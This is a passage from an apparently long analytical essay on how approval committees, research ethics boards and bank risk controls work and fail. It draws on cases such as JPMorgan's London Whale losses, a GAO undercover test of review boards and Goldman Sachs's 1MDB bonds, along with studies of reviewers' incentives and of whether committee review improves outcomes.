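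A pilot like this is good at revealing faulty systems, confused customers and legal problems, but six months in a good economy reveal little about how the product would perform in a recession. The pilot also can't show what happens once the bank owns a large share of the market. For example, a trading desk can sell $50 million of a bond in an afternoon without affecting the price, but if it tries to sell $50 billion, the price will fall before it finishes.

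A successful pilot also creates a group of people who want the limit raised. By the time of the review, the desk has customers, revenue and perhaps bonuses that depend on the product, while the committee's only reasons for caution are the original ones.

### How conditions weaken

Research boards traditionally had to review each continuing study at least once a year. In *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform* (1998), the inspector general of the US health department reported that boards did little of this continuing review. They had heavy caseloads, rarely visited researchers and relied mostly on their accounts. They also received many reports of harm from studies at other hospitals, without the totals needed to interpret them. If a board hears that three people somewhere have had heart attacks, it can't judge the danger without knowing whether 50 or 50,000 took the drug.

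The revised Common Rule ended annual review for most low-risk studies and for studies in which only data analysis remains. This sensibly let boards spend more time on dangerous studies, but it did not give them a better source of information. Large drug trials often have a separate monitoring committee that sees the combined results as they arrive. For first tests in people, the EMA suggests that such committees include experts from outside the study and requires their written conclusions before a trial moves to its next step.

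Outsiders seldom check whether the boards follow up properly. GAO found that the FDA inspected an average of 133 boards a year between 2010 and 2021, and that OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At the FDA's rate, inspectors would need about 17 years to visit each of the country's roughly 2,300 boards once.

Hospitals find it hard to abandon a practice even when the evidence against it is good. In 2001 a trial suggested that very strict control of blood sugar saved lives in intensive care, and many units gradually adopted it. In 2009 a much larger trial found that it raised the death rate from 24.9 to 27.5 percent. Daniel Niven and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care Units*, examined records from 113 American units and found little or no decline in the practice after the second trial.

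Hospitals do sometimes abandon a technology, but it can take more than a decade. Renda Soylemez Wiener and Gilbert Welch reported in *Trends in the Use of the Pulmonary Artery Catheter in the United States* (2007) that use of this heart-monitoring tube fell by 65 percent between 1993 and 2004, as studies failed to show that it helped patients.

Approved technology can be hard to withdraw, partly because withdrawal usually has no sponsor. A surgeon who wants a machine will fill in the forms and argue for it, but once the hospital has bought it and trained the staff, nobody's career depends on getting rid of it. A hospital can change this by giving each approval an end date. The surgeon then has to make the case for continuing to use the machine, and if nobody does, its use stops.

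### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan, the largest American bank, lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio that its managers had approved six years earlier. The bank had a new-product process, risk limits, daily reports and a group that checked its models. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) reconstructs how these controls failed.

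The portfolio belonged to JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invests deposits that the bank has not lent out. In 2006 the CIO obtained approval to begin trading credit derivatives, which work rather like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. JPMorgan described the trading as a hedge that would make money in a crisis, when the bank's loans would lose money. But the bank could not show Senate investigators which assets the portfolio was protecting or how it tested whether the protection worked. Later reviewers therefore had no clear purpose against which to judge what the portfolio had become.

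The contracts' net face value grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of the year, when a single bet had just earned about $400 million. That December, senior managers told the CIO to reduce the capital that its riskier assets tied up. The usual way is to sell the assets, but the traders instead added contracts that were meant to offset the old ones, and by the end of March 2012 the portfolio had reached $157 billion. On balance the traders were now selling insurance against default, so the portfolio would lose money in the kind of crisis it was supposed to protect against.

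The CIO broke its risk limits more than 330 times between January and the end of April. In April, the amount its portfolio could lose from a small change in the market was more than 1,000 percent over the limit. Traders, risk staff and managers received reports of the breaches but mostly ignored them or raised the limit. Regulators at the OCC also received notice of some breaches and did not follow up.

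The most revealing breach concerned value at risk, the same measure that had misled UBS. In January the CIO's trades pushed the bank over its $125 million limit. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase to $140 million after staff told him a new model would soon reduce the bank's value at risk. The new model took effect at the end of the month and immediately cut the CIO's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. The traders owned the same contracts as before, but they were now well within their limit and could buy more.

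A task force of JPMorgan's own managers (2013) later described how the bank had approved the model. The model's author worked for the CIO and had never built a value-at-risk model before. It ran on spreadsheets that someone had to fill in by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made the market look half as volatile as it was. The bank's model reviewers noticed some of the practical weaknesses but approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate it, which the CIO never did. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the CIO had hurried the reviewers. This is the bank's own account of its failure, though it doesn't make the managers who wrote it look good.

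By early March, another measure indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was close to the eventual loss. The CIO's senior risk officer dismissed the estimate as "garbage". The other figure he had was far lower and came from a model only weeks old.

Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, ordered the traders to stop trading on 23 March. By then they held so much of some contracts that rivals had noticed, and newspapers were soon calling one of the traders the London Whale. The bank could not sell quickly without driving prices against itself. The first quarter's loss was about $700 million, and most of the remaining losses came after the trading had stopped. In May JPMorgan went back to the old model, which nearly doubled its published figure for the CIO's value at risk in the first quarter.

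A small version of the portfolio could not have revealed this danger, because a bank can exit a small position at any time. The good results of 2011 were therefore very little evidence that a $157 billion portfolio was safe. Only a firm limit on size would have helped, with a new review required before the traders could exceed it.

European drug researchers must get approval for what the EMA calls a substantial amendment if they want to exceed the maximum exposure in their plan or shorten the time for reviewing results. JPMorgan's managers, by contrast, could raise a limit while their traders were breaking it, and could replace the model that measured the breach. A bank could instead send every large breach back to the committee that approved the activity, and keep the old measure in force until the traders are back under the limit. Some profitable trades would have to wait until the committee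 met. At JPMorgan, such a rule would have stopped the portfolio from growing in January, when it was about a third of its final size.

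## What those who sign gain and lose

A limit or a trial period works only if someone is willing to enforce it. Committee members are also employees, colleagues or contractors, and may lose something by refusing or approving a proposal. These stakes can make a committee stricter or laxer than it should be, even if every member reads the file carefully.

### The signer's threshold

Suppose that a signer, the person who accepts responsibility for an approval, loses *c* from a needless refusal and *h* from a harmful approval, and that the chance of harm is *p*. The expected loss from approving is *ph*. A refusal is needless only if the proposal was safe, so the expected loss from refusing is (1 − *p*)*c*. The signer expects to lose less by refusing when *ph* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *h*).

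In the earlier example of a full release, society gained 10 from a safe product and lost 100 from an unsafe one. Refusing a safe product therefore means missing a gain of 10, and society does better with a refusal when the probability that the product is unsafe is above 10/110, or 9.1 percent. A signer whose own gains and losses are in a different ratio will use a different threshold.

| Whose costs | Needless refusal (*c*) | Harmful approval (*h*) | Refuse above |
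|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| A reviewer whose employer mainly punishes harm | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| The same reviewer, if only one harm in four is traced to her | 1 | 5 | 16.7% |
| A reviewer who loses the same either way | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The first reviewer in the table would refuse a product with a 7 percent chance of being unsafe, which society should accept, and the last reviewer would approve one with a 30 percent chance, which society should refuse. A committee can make both mistakes in the same month if one applicant is a powerful colleague and the other works in a field where someone has just died.

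A reviewer's threshold for approval depends only on the ratio between what she loses from a needless refusal and what she loses from a harmful approval. If she loses 0.1 and 1 where society loses 10 and 100, she has the same threshold as society with a hundredth as much at stake. An organisation therefore doesn't need to threaten its reviewers with severe penalties, but it does need to make sure they lose something from either error.

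People seldom learn whether a refusal was needless, and a client who dislikes a refusal may take its business elsewhere even if the refusal was right. If a reviewer loses *r* from every refusal and *h* from every harmful approval, she should refuse only when the probability of harm, *p*, is greater than *r*/*h*. A reviewer who loses 5 from any refusal and 5 from a harmful approval would never refuse anything, because *p* cannot be greater than 1.

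### The fake device and the board that approved it

Commercial review boards have a clear reason to avoid refusing studies, since the companies that submit them can hire another board. In an undercover test described in *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), GAO investigators with no medical expertise sent three of these boards a study of a fake medical device that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk.

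The board that approved the study voted 7 to 0 and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had cleared the device for sale. The board did not check this claim in the FDA's online database and never saw the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned. It mainly asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade education could read.

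The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". These two boards were also businesses that wanted clients, so payment by the applicant does not always lead to a lax review. The investigators had picked boards that asked for little initial paperwork, and they did not test a university board for comparison. None of the three boards questioned the researcher's fake medical licence.

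The investigators also set up a fake review board and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!". One real company sent it plans for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. These companies evidently did not look hard at the board's quality, though they may only have wanted a quick answer.

ProPublica identified the board that approved the device as Coast IRB, of Colorado. According to GAO, Coast stopped accepting new studies of FDA-regulated products after the test became public, and it later closed. In this case *h* was the whole company, but the prospect of losing it was little deterrent beforehand, because an outsider was unlikely to notice a careless review unless someone got hurt. The federal health department had three employees to handle about 600 registrations and applications a month, and they did not check whether the information was true.

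### Who owns the boards, and who pays their members

Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, now dominate commercial review. GAO found that they handled about 92 percent of the drug research that independent boards reviewed in 2021. Their share of all drug research reviewed that year was about 44 percent, though the pandemic may have raised it by slowing down universities and hospitals.

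The Private Equity Stakeholder Project (2022), a group critical of private equity, described the market as a duopoly. That year, the investment firm Blackstone and CPP Investments, which manages Canada's national pension fund, agreed to take a majority stake in Advarra (*Investment will support next growth phase in Advarra's journey*). Two earlier private equity owners kept a share.

Commercial boards are popular partly because they are fast. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks from application to final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried about the profit motive, as some policymakers do, but they also credited the investors with better training and more staff. Nobody has shown that these boards approve more dangerous studies than others do.

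Consolidation could make a board stricter, because a client who dislikes a refusal has fewer other boards to turn to. A company that reviews thousands of studies also has more to lose from a scandal than a small one like Coast. But two large rivals can still compete on speed.

Some independent boards try to separate their members from the company's finances by forbidding them to own shares in the company and keeping sales staff out of meetings. Federal rules do not require this, because they cover members' personal conflicts of interest but not those of the organisation that runs the board. Universities have such conflicts too, because they receive money for the research their boards approve.

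Personal conflicts of interest attracted attention after Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a gene therapy experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The lead investigator held shares in a company that stood to gain from the results, according to *Members of the Same Club*, a study of how boards handle such conflicts. *Financial Relationships between Institutional Review Board Members and Industry* (2006), by Eric Campbell and colleagues, surveyed board members at American academic institutions. Of those surveyed, 36 percent reported at least one financial relationship with a company in the previous year, such as consulting, royalties or research funding.

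The Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials* reported that more than 85 percent of surveyed committee members thought industry ties did not influence their colleagues' decisions. This is weak reassurance, because influence is hard to see in someone else's vote and the members had an interest in believing it was absent. The survey also did not compare the votes of members with and without industry ties, so it could not show whether those ties influenced decisions.

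Members have since become more likely to disclose conflicts of interest. According to GAO, the share of members with a conflict who did not always disclose it to the board fell from 45 percent in the 2005 survey to 20 percent in a 2014 repeat. But in 2014, 25 percent of those with a conflict still voted on a study it affected. Banning everyone with industry ties would solve this, but boards would lose many of the people who know most about new drugs and devices. Enforcing the Common Rule's existing limits on members with a conflict would be a better compromise.

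### Goldman Sachs and the 1MDB bonds

In 2012 and 2013 the investment bank Goldman Sachs arranged three bond sales for 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund. Bankers, officials and their associates stole more than $2.7 billion of the $6.5 billion raised. Goldman bought each bond issue with its own money before reselling it, so each issue needed approval from several committees, including the Firmwide Capital Committee.

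Goldman admitted what happened in a statement of facts that was part of its 2020 settlement with the US Department of Justice. The central figure was Jho Low, a Malaysian financier close to the prime minister. Goldman's compliance and intelligence staff had repeatedly refused to accept him as a client because they could not establish where his money came from. In 2010 a regional head of compliance complained that a colleague would not take no for an answer, and in 2011 another senior compliance employee wrote that the bank had "pretty much zero appetite" for a relationship with Low.

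Two Goldman bankers, Tim Leissner and Roger Ng, went on working with Low in secret. In February 2012 Low told them that the first bond sale would require bribes to officials in Malaysia and Abu Dhabi. The control staff suspected that Low was involved, and at a capital committee meeting on 4 April someone asked Leissner directly. He said that Low had only arranged one meeting. Ng was present and did not correct him. The committees approved the sale in May, and Goldman recorded fees of about $192.5 million, or 11 percent of the $1.75 billion bond issue.

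The committee was right to ask its question but put it to the wrong person. Goldman's control staff had searched bankers' emails in other deals, and a search of Leissner's would have found several messages connecting Low to the bonds. The staff did not search his emails for this deal or the next two, although the warning signs grew. 1MDB asked for a second $1.75 billion within months, before it had spent the first, and then for $3 billion with no identified use. Goldman did not check what had happened to the earlier money.

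The committee also got its information from people who wanted the deal. Its main source was a set of memos that the deal team wrote under the supervision of senior bankers such as Leissner, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2020). In the memo for the first sale, the team told the committee to expect "significant follow on business", including a role in a future share sale. A committee could reasonably want to know this, but it also made members aware of the business the bank would lose if they refused.

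The control staff had rejected Low when only a private account was at stake, but the same staff accepted a denial that he was involved when the bonds would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in fees. Greed is one possible explanation. Another is that Low's name was on the client applications, while the bankers hid his part in the bonds and lied about it. Still, an unverified denial from a banker who had already tried to bring Low in should not have reassured anyone for long.

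Goldman earned more than $600 million from the bonds and related business. In 2020, the Department of Justice announced that the bank had agreed to pay more than $2.9 billion to authorities in several countries. Even if the bank had foreseen a penalty of that size, it could have expected to profit from the deals as long as the chance of getting caught was below about one in five. This estimate excludes a separate settlement with Malaysia and the damage to the bank's reputation.

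Goldman also took back or withheld about $174 million in pay from current and former executives. Lloyd Blankfein, the former chief executive, said that leaders had to "accept some consequences for things that go wrong on your watch", according to *Goldman Sachs Malaysia Arm Pleads Guilty in 1MDB Fraud*. But these consequences came seven years after the last bond sale, and people who approve deals may not expect to stay at the bank that long.

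Stanton (2012), a former staff member of the commission that investigated the financial crisis, studied twelve financial firms and named Goldman and JPMorgan among those with strong risk management. He wrote this in February 2012, while JPMorgan's London traders were breaking their limits and two months before Leissner's denial.

Stanton's account of the other firms shows how badly a refusal can damage a person's career. The mortgage company Freddie Mac fired its chief risk officer, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers moved its own to a less important post. The broker MF Global dismissed a risk officer who had challenged the size of its bet on European government debt. Bets of this kind later helped bankrupt the firm. An employee who has seen this will put a high value on *r*.

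### Fear of regulators

Critics more often accuse university boards of being too strict. Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, interviewed 46 chairs, members and staff of American boards. In *The Ethics Police?* (2011), he reported that many of them played down their power, saying they only applied the regulations and answered to federal agencies. *Local IRBs vs. Federal Agencies* (2012), based on the same interviews, describes boards that feared federal audits and found the agencies' expectations unclear, which encouraged them to read the rules strictly.

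Review boards had some reason to be afraid. In July 2001, the month after Ellen Roche died in the hexamethonium study, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) suspended almost all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins for several days. Its predecessor had done the same at Duke University's medical centre in 1999. Such a suspension halts hundreds of unrelated studies. No agency suspends a university for turning down a good study, so the board's loss from approving a harmful study (*h*) is very large, while its loss from rejecting a good one (*c*) is little more than a colleague's anger.

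Interviews can show that committee members felt afraid, but not how many good studies they blocked out of fear. Committees rarely refuse a study outright, so their strictness is easier to see in delays, extra forms and demands for changes, such as the irrelevant consent sections in Green's study of veterans' clinics.

Fear can also lead boards to worry about the wrong things. Federal inspectors check whether a board followed the regulations, and GAO found that neither of the two main agencies has worked out how to measure whether boards protect people. The safest course for a frightened board is therefore to keep perfect records. The sociologist Sarah Babb describes in *Regulating Human Research* (2020) how universities responded to the suspensions by handing much of the work to professional compliance staff. A board that is strict about paperwork can still be lax about danger, as Coast was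 when it corrected the reading level of a consent form for a device that did not exist.

### How pay changes screening

Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper tested the effect of pay directly in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015). They asked experienced loan officers from Indian banks to judge real past loan applications, without telling them which borrowers had repaid. Some officers earned a commission for every loan they approved. Others earned money for each approved loan that had been repaid and lost money for each one that had not.

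Loan officers who were paid for good results examined the files more thoroughly and made more profitable decisions. Those on more permissive pay schemes also rated the same loans as less risky. The threshold formula misses this effect because it treats a reviewer's estimate of the danger as separate from her interests. A commission raises her threshold and also lowers her estimate of *p*, so she may approve a bad loan sincerely believing it is good. Asking reviewers to be honest about their doubts won't help much if the way they are paid has already removed them.

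A large American bank tried something similar with real money, switching some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made. Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David report in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014) that these officers became 31 percent more likely to approve an application, made loans 15 percent larger and had 28 percent more defaults.

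The usual remedy is to pay bonuses later, so that losses have time to appear. For *The 2007-09 Financial Crisis*, Ashby (2010) interviewed 20 risk professionals and concluded that the terms of a bonus matter more than its size, and that banks should award bonuses over longer periods. But Cole and colleagues found that delaying the officers' pay by a few months made good incentives less effective, because people care less about money they will get later.

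The two findings are compatible. In the experiment, the delay had only a downside because the outcome of each loan was already known, whereas in a real bank, waiting gives people time to find out which loans were bad. A bank should therefore wait only about as long as the harm takes to appear, which is hard to do for a new product because nobody knows how long that is.

Loan officers judge many similar cases and soon see how most of them turn out, whereas a committee might judge only one new technology a year, so paying its members by results would mostly reward luck.

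### Answering for the process

Organisations can instead judge reviewers by how they reached a decision. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, 1999) reviews the experiments and finds that making people answer for their judgements improves their thinking only under particular conditions. People think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason for asking, and be more interested in the process than in the outcome.

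Accountability can make judgement worse. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who have already committed themselves look for reasons why they were right. *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, showed this with students who divided a marketing budget after an earlier choice had gone badly. Those who expected to be judged on results put more money into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on their method.

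Committees often fail to meet these conditions. Members usually know that the chief executive wants the launch, and a committee that reviews a product for the second or third time is defending its own earlier approval. Goldman's committees were in that position with the later 1MDB bonds. A review by people who did not take part in the first decision would avoid the second problem, but someone would have to teach them about the product.

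Most of the early experiments used students and low stakes, and a larger test had more mixed results. For *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly divided more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament by what they had to answer for. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their method, and the gap grew over time. However, those who answered for their method were better at sharing useful knowledge.

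Forecasters in a tournament can learn from being judged by outcomes because they find out repeatedly whether they were right. A committee could get similar feedback on routine proposals by recording each member's estimate of the risk and checking it later. The first proposal of its kind has no earlier outcomes to learn from, so members can fairly be judged only on the process they followed.

A reviewer could ask whether the members tested the claim on which the approval most depended, instead of judging the paperwork. At Goldman, the question would have been whether anyone had checked Leissner's answer. The control staff would have failed that test in April 2012, before any money had disappeared, even if Leissner had been telling the truth.

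### Shared sign-off

Committee members share responsibility for an approval. Suppose that ten members share the blame for harm, so that each loses 2 instead of 20, but that a member who objects has to face the applicant alone and loses 1. The probability of harm above which she objects rises from 4.8 percent to 33 percent. If the whole committee also shared the loss from objecting, each member would lose only 0.1 and the threshold would return to 4.8 percent. Sharing blame is therefore harmful when members have to bear the loss from objecting individually. A secret first vote would reduce that difference between approving and objecting.

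Psychologists have seen people do less when others share the responsibility. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. The figures don't carry over to the calmer task of reading a file for a meeting, but a committee member who assumes that a colleague has checked the animal data is making the same kind of mistake.

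Organisations can also leave responsibility to one another. At Johns Hopkins, Togias and the board each said they had relied on the other. OHRP has since made clear that an American institution using an outside board is not liable for that board's breaches of the Common Rule. Some people GAO interviewed said this let more institutions hand over their reviews without fear of liability. This approach sensibly puts the blame on the people who made the decision, but it gives the institution less reason to check whether the board is any good.

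### One accountable manager

After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016 the Senior Managers Regime has required each bank to give regulators a written statement of what each top manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager only if they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, so managers are in effect judged on the steps they took.

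The regime has produced one case that closely resembles a decision to launch a new technology. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the supplier running the new system was ready. He had relied too much on the supplier's assurances, the same weakness that let Togias and Leissner through.

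Fines like this are rare, so it is hard to tell whether the regime has changed many decisions. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. But they may have been reluctant to criticise their own supervisor's policy.

Nineteenth-century marriage law provides better evidence that personal liability reduces risk. *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, examines New England bank managers, who could lose their own money if their bank failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change, so some bankers had less to lose than colleagues who had married a few years earlier. The banks run by those with less to lose borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more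 in the depression of the 1870s. The bankers probably did not choose their wedding dates with bank risk in mind, so this study is closer to an experiment than most comparisons between banks.

These bankers shared in their banks' profits as well as the losses, so being too cautious also reduced their income. A compliance officer named as the accountable manager would not lose income this way. By the threshold formula, raising her *h* without raising her *c* makes her refuse more good proposals. The manager who gains from the product is therefore a better choice for the named role, alongside an independent reviewer who can block the launch and whose pay does not depend on the decision.

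## Whether committee review improves outcomes

A committee that can block a launch costs money and will sometimes hold up something good, so an organisation needs to know whether having one means that fewer people are harmed or more people benefit. Most research on approval committees instead covers procedure, such as how long decisions take, because records of it are available.

### Ethics boards

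*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011), by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady, covers 43 studies of American institutional review boards, none of which evaluated how well the boards protected people. The studies examined who sat on the boards, how long reviews took and how differently boards treated the same proposal.

A wider search, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, found 198 studies published between 1979 and 2014. None was a controlled trial of a review procedure. About three-quarters looked at administration, and only seven studied the research participants. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either measurably. One study followed up the projects that a British committee had approved in the 1970s and found that researchers had completed 43 percent and abandoned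 20 percent, but these figures are little help in judging what happened to the patients.

The burdens of review are a little clearer. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, examined 52 studies and counted something as a burden only if it did not add to the protection of participants. They concluded that boards did impose burdens, especially when several local boards reviewed the same study, but that the evidence was too thin to estimate their size. Their definition is sensible, but applying it requires measuring how much review protects participants, and that research is missing.

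Delay may be the greatest harm from committee review. In *A method to estimate the cost in lives of ethics board review of biomedical research* (2011), Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider proposed a way to count the resulting deaths. If a trial shows that a treatment prevents one death in every 50 patients, and 50,000 patients a year could have it, each month of delay leads to about 83 deaths that the treatment would have prevented. This assumes that the treatment works, that doctors adopt it promptly and that the board, rather than a shortage of money or staff, caused the delay. The estimate also leaves out any deaths that the board's changes prevented.

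### What American agencies have done

Official bodies have asked for better evidence since at least 1998, when the health department's inspector general recommended developing performance measures for boards. A presidential commission made a similar request in 2011. The agencies still relied on inspections, which check whether boards follow the rules. GAO found that only 4 percent of FDA inspections between 2010 and 2021 led to the most serious finding. The most common failings in the FDA's letters to boards were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, and correcting these does not necessarily make anyone safer.

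The number of studies each board reviews is uncertain. Ninety-six organisations reported the same number of studies for every board they ran. One of them added up the studies reviewed by its eight boards and entered the total for each board. Without reliable counts, the agencies can't calculate even a crude rate of harm per study.

In 2023 GAO recommended that the agencies bring experts together to examine possible measures of the boards' effectiveness and adopt them where appropriate. The health department asked its advisory committee on research protections (SACHRP) for advice. SACHRP (2023) replied that inspections, accreditation and training were only proxies for effectiveness. It said the worst abuses seemed to have become rarer, but without a randomised trial or something similar it was hard to tell how much of this was due to the boards. The committee also warned that boards might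 concentrate on whatever the agencies measured, as schools teach to a test.

The agencies discussed four approaches at a public meeting in October 2024. GAO has since closed its recommendation as implemented, although the department adopted no new measure. GAO's other recommendations, on inspections and on the faulty counts, were still open in December 2025, when the department said that staff cuts at OHRP were slowing the work. Independent boards reviewed about half of the research the FDA regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it chose for inspection. The FDA now plans to inspect them at least once every five years, which is sensible but means more inspections of the same kind.

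### Hospital savings and influence

Hospital evaluations focus more on results, but mostly on financial results and whether managers took the advice. Most of the 18 studies that Gagnon and colleagues reviewed reported positive effects. In Austria, evaluators estimated that each report used in a decision to cut back on a technology saved about 3 million euros, with a range from zero to 12 million.

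McGill's assessment unit produced its own figures for adopted recommendations and savings. Gagnon and colleagues say that outsiders have evaluated very few of these programmes and that clear comparison groups are lacking.

The share of a committee's recommendations that a hospital adopts also measures the committee's influence rather than the quality of its advice. The American teaching hospital that bought the disastrous gallstone machine did so on its task force's advice, so the task force would have scored 100 percent on this measure.

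In the 2025 worldwide survey by Di Bidino and colleagues, 45 percent of assessment units rated their own influence on decisions as "medium", the most common rating. About 59 percent had no indicators for tracking their impact, so the ratings are mostly impressions.

A programme can also have very little influence. *An Evaluation of the Development and Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Health Technology* (Landaas, 2021) describes a well-funded scheme that Finland began for its hospitals in 2006. Decisions took about a year on average, clinicians lost interest, and the scheme rarely affected what hospitals did.

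### The University of Washington programme

Erik Landaas wrote about a programme he had helped set up at the University of Washington's hospitals in Seattle. Between July 2017 and April 2019, its staff reviewed 11 technologies and estimated savings of about $5.9 million. Three decisions accounted for more than four-fifths of that. One was to refuse general use of a $2,900 urine test for bladder cancer, which saved an estimated $1.5 million a year. That is roughly the price of using the test for all 507 bladder cancer screens the hospitals did each year, so the saving would be half as large if doctors would have ordered it for only half of them.

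Landaas also compared his hospital with others, which is rare in this field. The programme had approved a device that destroys liver tumours with microwaves, to replace one that used an electric current. He counted liver tumour treatments at the university's main hospital and at five similar hospitals, before and after the change. As a check, he did the same for a heart valve operation in which the hospital had begun using a new filter without asking the programme to review it.

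| Average number of procedures per quarter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Liver treatments, University of Washington | 33.6 | 27.0 |
| Liver treatments, five comparison hospitals | 19.9 | 26.1 |
| Heart valve operations, University of Washington | 68 | 88 |
| Heart valve operations, twelve comparison hospitals | 50 | 70 |

After adjusting for differences between the hospitals, he found that his hospital performed about 19 fewer liver treatments per quarter than expected from the trend at the other hospitals. He found no clear difference for the heart operation. The cost of liver treatments also fell at his hospital and rose at the others.

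This comparison has a serious flaw as evidence for the programme. Landaas excluded hospitals that had a formal assessment programme or used the microwave device, so his own hospital had both and the comparison hospitals had neither. His hospital bought the device partly to reduce repeat treatments, so the device alone could explain the fall. In that case, the programme deserves credit only if the hospital would not have bought the device without it. Landaas acknowledges that surgeons joining or leaving could also have changed the numbers. The study did not measure whether patients lived longer.

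The programme also gathered some evidence on the bladder cancer test, which it had refused, by letting one urologist try it on a small group of patients whose earlier results were unclear. Over the following year, six patients who had the test needed 20 follow-up examinations, compared with 30 for six similar patients who did not. With only 12 patients, the difference could easily be chance. Still, the hospital then allowed all its urologists to use the test for patients of this kind. Without the pilot, it would have had no results of its own to consider when reconsidering the test.

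### Risk managers and bank losses

Good studies of whether banks' new-product committees improve outcomes are hard to find, if any exist. The closest evidence concerns the risk managers who often sit on these committees. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012; published in the Journal of Finance in 2013) covers 72 large American banking groups that together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

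Ellul and Yerramilli used the banks' annual reports and other filings to score each bank for every year. The score depended on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its independent directors had experience in finance. The researchers combined these items into one index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gave more weight to items that tended to rise and fall together.

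Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger mainly by the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days, about 12 days a year. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had smaller falls on those days in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better returns for shareholders. In a 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that high-scoring banks had also held fewer of the mortgage securities that caused many of the losses.

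The risk managers may not have caused any of this. A cautious bank might appoint a powerful risk officer, but it might also have avoided risky mortgages without one. Some of the paper's own evidence supports this explanation. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next 11 years, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change, even after a crisis.

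Ellul and Yerramilli addressed part of this problem by comparing each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010, which removes the effect of any difference between banks that stays constant. A bank still had lower risk in the year after its index rose. But a bank that becomes more cautious might promote its risk officer and sell its risky assets at about the same time. The researchers ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole link, but admitted that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

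Researchers had a better test after the 2008 financial crisis, when the Dodd-Frank Act required American banking groups with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with more than $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Banks just above and just below a threshold should be similar in other ways, so a difference in risk between them would probably come from the requirement. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, found no evidence that either requirement affected risk. The result for risk officers is weaker because, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues explain in a 2023 summary, too few banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold for this comparison.

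An earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), also reported that risk fell after the law passed. A simple before-and-after comparison might have made the committees appear responsible for the decline.

The two findings are compatible if authority matters more than the existence of a committee. A law that makes a bank appoint a risk officer can't make the chief executive listen, and the officer's rank and pay count heavily in Ellul and Yerramilli's index. Neither study can rule out another explanation, that the bank's attitude to risk decided everything and the risk officer made no difference.

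### Why outcomes are hard to measure

Serious harm is rare in most research, so a fair test of review needs a very large number of people. Suppose 1 in 10,000 subjects suffers a serious avoidable harm, and a better method of review would halve that rate. A trial would need about 470,000 subjects under each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. According to GAO, about 38,000 people took part in the trials behind the 50 new treatments that one FDA centre reported approving in 2021. The test would need about 25 times as many people.

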